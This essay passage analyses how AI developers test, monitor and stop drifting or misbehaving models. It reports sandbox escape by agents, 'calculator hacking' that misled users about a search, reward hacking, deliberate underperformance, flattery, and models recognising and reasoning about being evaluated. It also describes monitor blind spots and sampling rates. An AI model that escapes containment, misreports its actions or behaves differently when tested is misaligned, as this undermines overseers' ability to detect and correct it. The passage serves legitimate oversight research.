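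A cautious developer plans for the fastest drift that anyone can credibly argue for. If specialists can't agree on that rate, no trigger guarantees safety, but the developer can still stop the change itself. Freezing the system on the day of a bad result, before anyone has analysed the result, removes *d* and *R* from the formula. If the system drifts 2 points a week and is tested every four weeks, the highest safe trigger is then 2 points again. However, the developer will sometimes freeze a healthy system.

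No trigger works against a sudden change. If an update takes the system past *D* the day after a test, harm begins immediately and can last for the full eight weeks in the first row. The flattering version of GPT-4o arrived in a single update, and the damage lasted days instead of weeks because users complained and OpenAI had an earlier version ready. Releasing each update to 1 per cent of users first would expose fewer people to harm, but it would also delay the benefits, and a small group may not encounter an uncommon failure.

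In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took more than 30 hours to get from their sandbox into Hugging Face's systems. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its new monitors, which issued an alert about 30 minutes after the escape. When a model in training reached the internet in September, the monitors detected it within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

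Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* ("OpenAI: its monitoring would have raised the alarm 30 hours before the Hugging Face case") notes that the replay is OpenAI's own reconstruction and that no independent check has been published. OpenAI also expanded the monitors after that incident, so the September alert is better evidence than the replay. Faster oversight requires more than extra computing for monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security standards for research environments caused significant expense and delays.

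### Rarity

A test can also be on time and find nothing. If a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 10,000, the chance that *n* independent test runs all miss it is

*(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ*

If a behaviour occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations, a test of 3,000 runs has about a 74 per cent chance of missing it, and a test of 30,000 runs about a 5 per cent chance. A hypothetical service with ten million conversations a day would produce about 1,000 cases daily. Rarity also delays detection. A developer who makes 3,000 runs every four weeks needs nearly four rounds on average, or about 15 weeks, to see the first case, and may then dismiss it as a fluke.

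The calculation assumes that the test runs resemble real use. In its review of earlier work, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) distinguishes methods that look for rare failures across many inputs from methods that study the randomness in a model's answers. A tester who asks the same 30 questions 100 times each may catch a rare bad answer, but will miss a failure that only an unusual request triggers. Red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, finds failures faster. But because the testers choose inputs for that purpose, the results are a poor guide to how often ordinary users would encounter the same failures.

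*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, estimates how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use. The team took ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, removed identifying details, kept everything up to a user's message and had a newer model write the next answer. Another model then checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, it finalised its forecasts before looking at the rates in real use.

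The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's older set of deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, but they were more accurate than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

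Even samples of this size can miss rare behaviour. With about 700,000 answers from real use, the team could count on noticing a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least once in about 35,000 answers, assuming the review catches every behaviour that appears ten times or more. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in a simulation of one million.

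In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use results from one set of test queries to predict how a model will behave across a much larger set. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model will produce the harmful behaviour, instead of recording only whether it did. The highest probabilities rise predictably as they test more queries, so they can forecast results for up to 1,000 times as many. This could greatly reduce the testing a developer has to do. But someone has to specify the behaviour first, and a forecast for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

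Large realistic samples require computing power, and the best ones consist of private conversations that only the developer holds. Outsiders can use public collections instead. When Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts were still accurate enough to give an outside auditor a rough idea of which failures are common.

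### False alarms and late detection

A trigger as low as the 2 points in the first row of the delay table needs a large test. If a model's true refusal rate stays at 98 per cent and the developer asks 100 questions, the result will be 96 per cent or lower about one time in seven by chance. With 1,000 questions, that happens less than once in 10,000 tests.

The developer could keep the small test and wait for the next one to confirm a bad result before acting. Both tests would then give a false alarm only about one time in 50. But the wait adds another four weeks:

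*10 − 1 × (4 + 4 + 1 + 3) = −2*

No trigger would then prevent harm, even at the slower rate of drift. Repeating the test immediately with new questions avoids most of the wait and requires only one more test. If the harm would be severe, the developer may prefer to act on the first result and accept the false alarms.

The same choice arises with monitors that read the records of agents' work. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a second-hand account of an experiment, reports that AI auditors caught about 98 per cent of reward hacking but raised 1.5 false alarms for every real catch. They also caught 71 to 81 per cent of artificial cases in which a model deliberately underperformed. If misconduct were ten times rarer in practice than in the experiment, the auditors would raise at least 15 false alarms for every real catch.

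People can't read all these records. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on using AI to analyse them and still had doubts about whether the AI was describing the other agents truthfully. A developer could afford this after a major incident but not for every alert.

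### Unmeasured behaviour

Larger and more frequent tests help only if the developer is measuring the right behaviour. A model may refuse 98 per cent of dangerous requests in both January and June but start inventing the sources it cites in between, which no number of refusal tests would show. At OpenAI, for example, nobody counted how often models mentioned goblins until one researcher asked for it.

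"Calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1, misled users more seriously. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI had no category for this at the time. Williams and colleagues later ran an automated audit that checked simulated answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, and concluded that it would have found calculator hacking before the release. They consider this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour.

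In an open-ended review, reviewers start with what the model did and look for anything odd, so they can find problems that are missing from the list of indicators. Once they have described a new behaviour, developers can add it to the list and measure it. The measurements may still be inaccurate. For example, Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments.

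Monitoring can miss entire settings as well as particular behaviours. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), as Diario TI reports, that the July incident began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not switched on. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that rules tend to push harm towards where monitoring is weaker, because companies and users adapt to the rules. OpenAI's gap looks more like an oversight than a result of such adaptation. Oversights and adaptation are both reasons to check regularly what the monitors don't cover.

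OpenAI now sends a random 5 per cent of the activity that its first detectors do not flag to the next stage of review, because it is still testing whether those detectors recognise unknown kinds of misalignment. If they miss a new behaviour completely, it must occur about 60 times for the sample to have a 95 per cent chance of including it. The reviewing model must then recognise it as a problem. Sampling 10 per cent would reduce the number of occurrences needed to about 30, but double the amount of sampled activity to review.

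Rules also need ongoing review. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends that public bodies review their arrangements every three or six months, along with any incidents, near misses and model updates. His framework combines earlier reports and has not been tested in practice.

In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes a measure's reliability (whether it gives consistent results) from its validity (whether it reflects the danger in question). A test can be reliable without being valid. In analyzing Anthropic's first policy, she adds that several models acting together might cause a catastrophe that tests of one model at a time could miss.

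### Response to measurement

An indicator loses value if the system behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models can often tell when someone is evaluating them. Williams and colleagues found the same with GPT-5.2 when they showed it records of finished sessions and asked whether each came from a test. The model answered yes for 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from conventional tests and 5.38 per cent of those from real use. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious formatting features.

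A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so Williams and colleagues also had a monitor read GPT-5.2's reasoning. The model reasoned explicitly that it was being evaluated in 26.8 per cent of cases in tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals of its own), compared with 1.2 per cent in tests for reward hacking and 0.018 per cent in real use. The problem may grow, because a test that looked realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes.

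OpenAI found that models that often reason about how they will be judged respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One would expect the opposite, that models behave better when they know they are being tested and tests therefore understate the danger. Models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing models even though its absolute scores were off. Relying on a fixed minimum score is therefore riskier than comparing two versions, provided that both recognise tests about equally well.

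Monitoring models in real use avoids much of this problem, but it depends on monitorability, which OpenAI defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Altman and Brockman say OpenAI has found that monitorability can fall as models become more capable. It can also fall when a model's training score depends on how its reasoning looks.

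The evidence for a fall in monitorability is weaker than the evidence on test recognition. Williams and colleagues think that models' reasoning generally still reveals their intentions, but warn that future models may reason less legibly or leave out important steps. When they hid the reasoning from the graders in the WildChat experiment, the average error for misaligned actions rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI measures monitorability during training and before release, so it can serve as an indicator too. If it falls, a lack of alerts from a monitor is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

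Tests built from real conversations are much harder to recognise. GPT-5.2 classed 5.12 per cent of the simulated sessions as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. This is harder to do with agents, because a developer can't run an unreleased model on live systems just to see what it does. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex. When a model was asked to pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones, it chose the simulated record 11.6 per cent of the time at first. After the team gave the imitating model the original records, the matching code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would produce.

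The imitation takes a lot of engineering, and tests based on past use can't show what people will do with abilities that earlier models lacked. Keeping the monitors' findings out of the training score protects monitorability, but training then leaves some misconduct uncorrected even though the developer can see it.

### No power to act

In April 2025, OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o, but OpenAI had no rule for how to respond to their unease, and the launch went ahead. If nobody can act on a warning, *R* in the delay formula has no upper limit, and even slow drift eventually becomes harmful.

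OpenAI's Control Room enforces orders to stop research work. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, each research job registers with it and receives an identifier. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. If someone has withdrawn it, the request fails. The job's own program may keep running, but it gets nothing more from the model, so the stop works even if that program is faulty. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the system stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests.

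*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that all requests fail if Control Room becomes unavailable. This is the safer default, but a fault in one service could then halt much of the company's research. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how often it has used the control or how many false alerts have led to interventions.

A switch is little use if people have to argue about who may use it. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy under which developers settle this before an incident. They work out how their model could cause harm, choose triggers such as unusual patterns of use, and write a playbook that gives each person a role and a line of communication. Xavier would have some responses, such as tighter access or suspension, start automatically. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts comes close to this.

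People may hesitate to use a response that stops everything. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a graded one for organisations that take advice from AI:

*decision = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × established method's recommendation*

The weight *α* lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the evidence for the AI's reliability weakens. If the AI recommends putting 40 per cent of a fund into shares, the established method gives 20 per cent and *α* is 0.5, the organisation invests 30 per cent. In Dixon's simulations, a simpler rule that moved quickly back towards the established method did best when the AI was consistently poor, while his adaptive policy did best when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high. An agent's actions can't always be averaged, since it either deletes a file or doesn't, but a developer can withdraw its permissions one at a time.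 Either way, somebody has to pay to keep the fallback working, and a developer who wants to be able to roll back a model has the same expense.

Incentives may also discourage managers from using their authority to stop a training run, because a false alarm causes a visible loss, while letting a dangerous run continue may, by luck, have no consequences for them. Kasirzadeh calls for ways to hold developers accountable when they wrongly classify a dangerous model as safe. This would need outside investigators with access to the original records, because a company that missed a danger may not know that it did.
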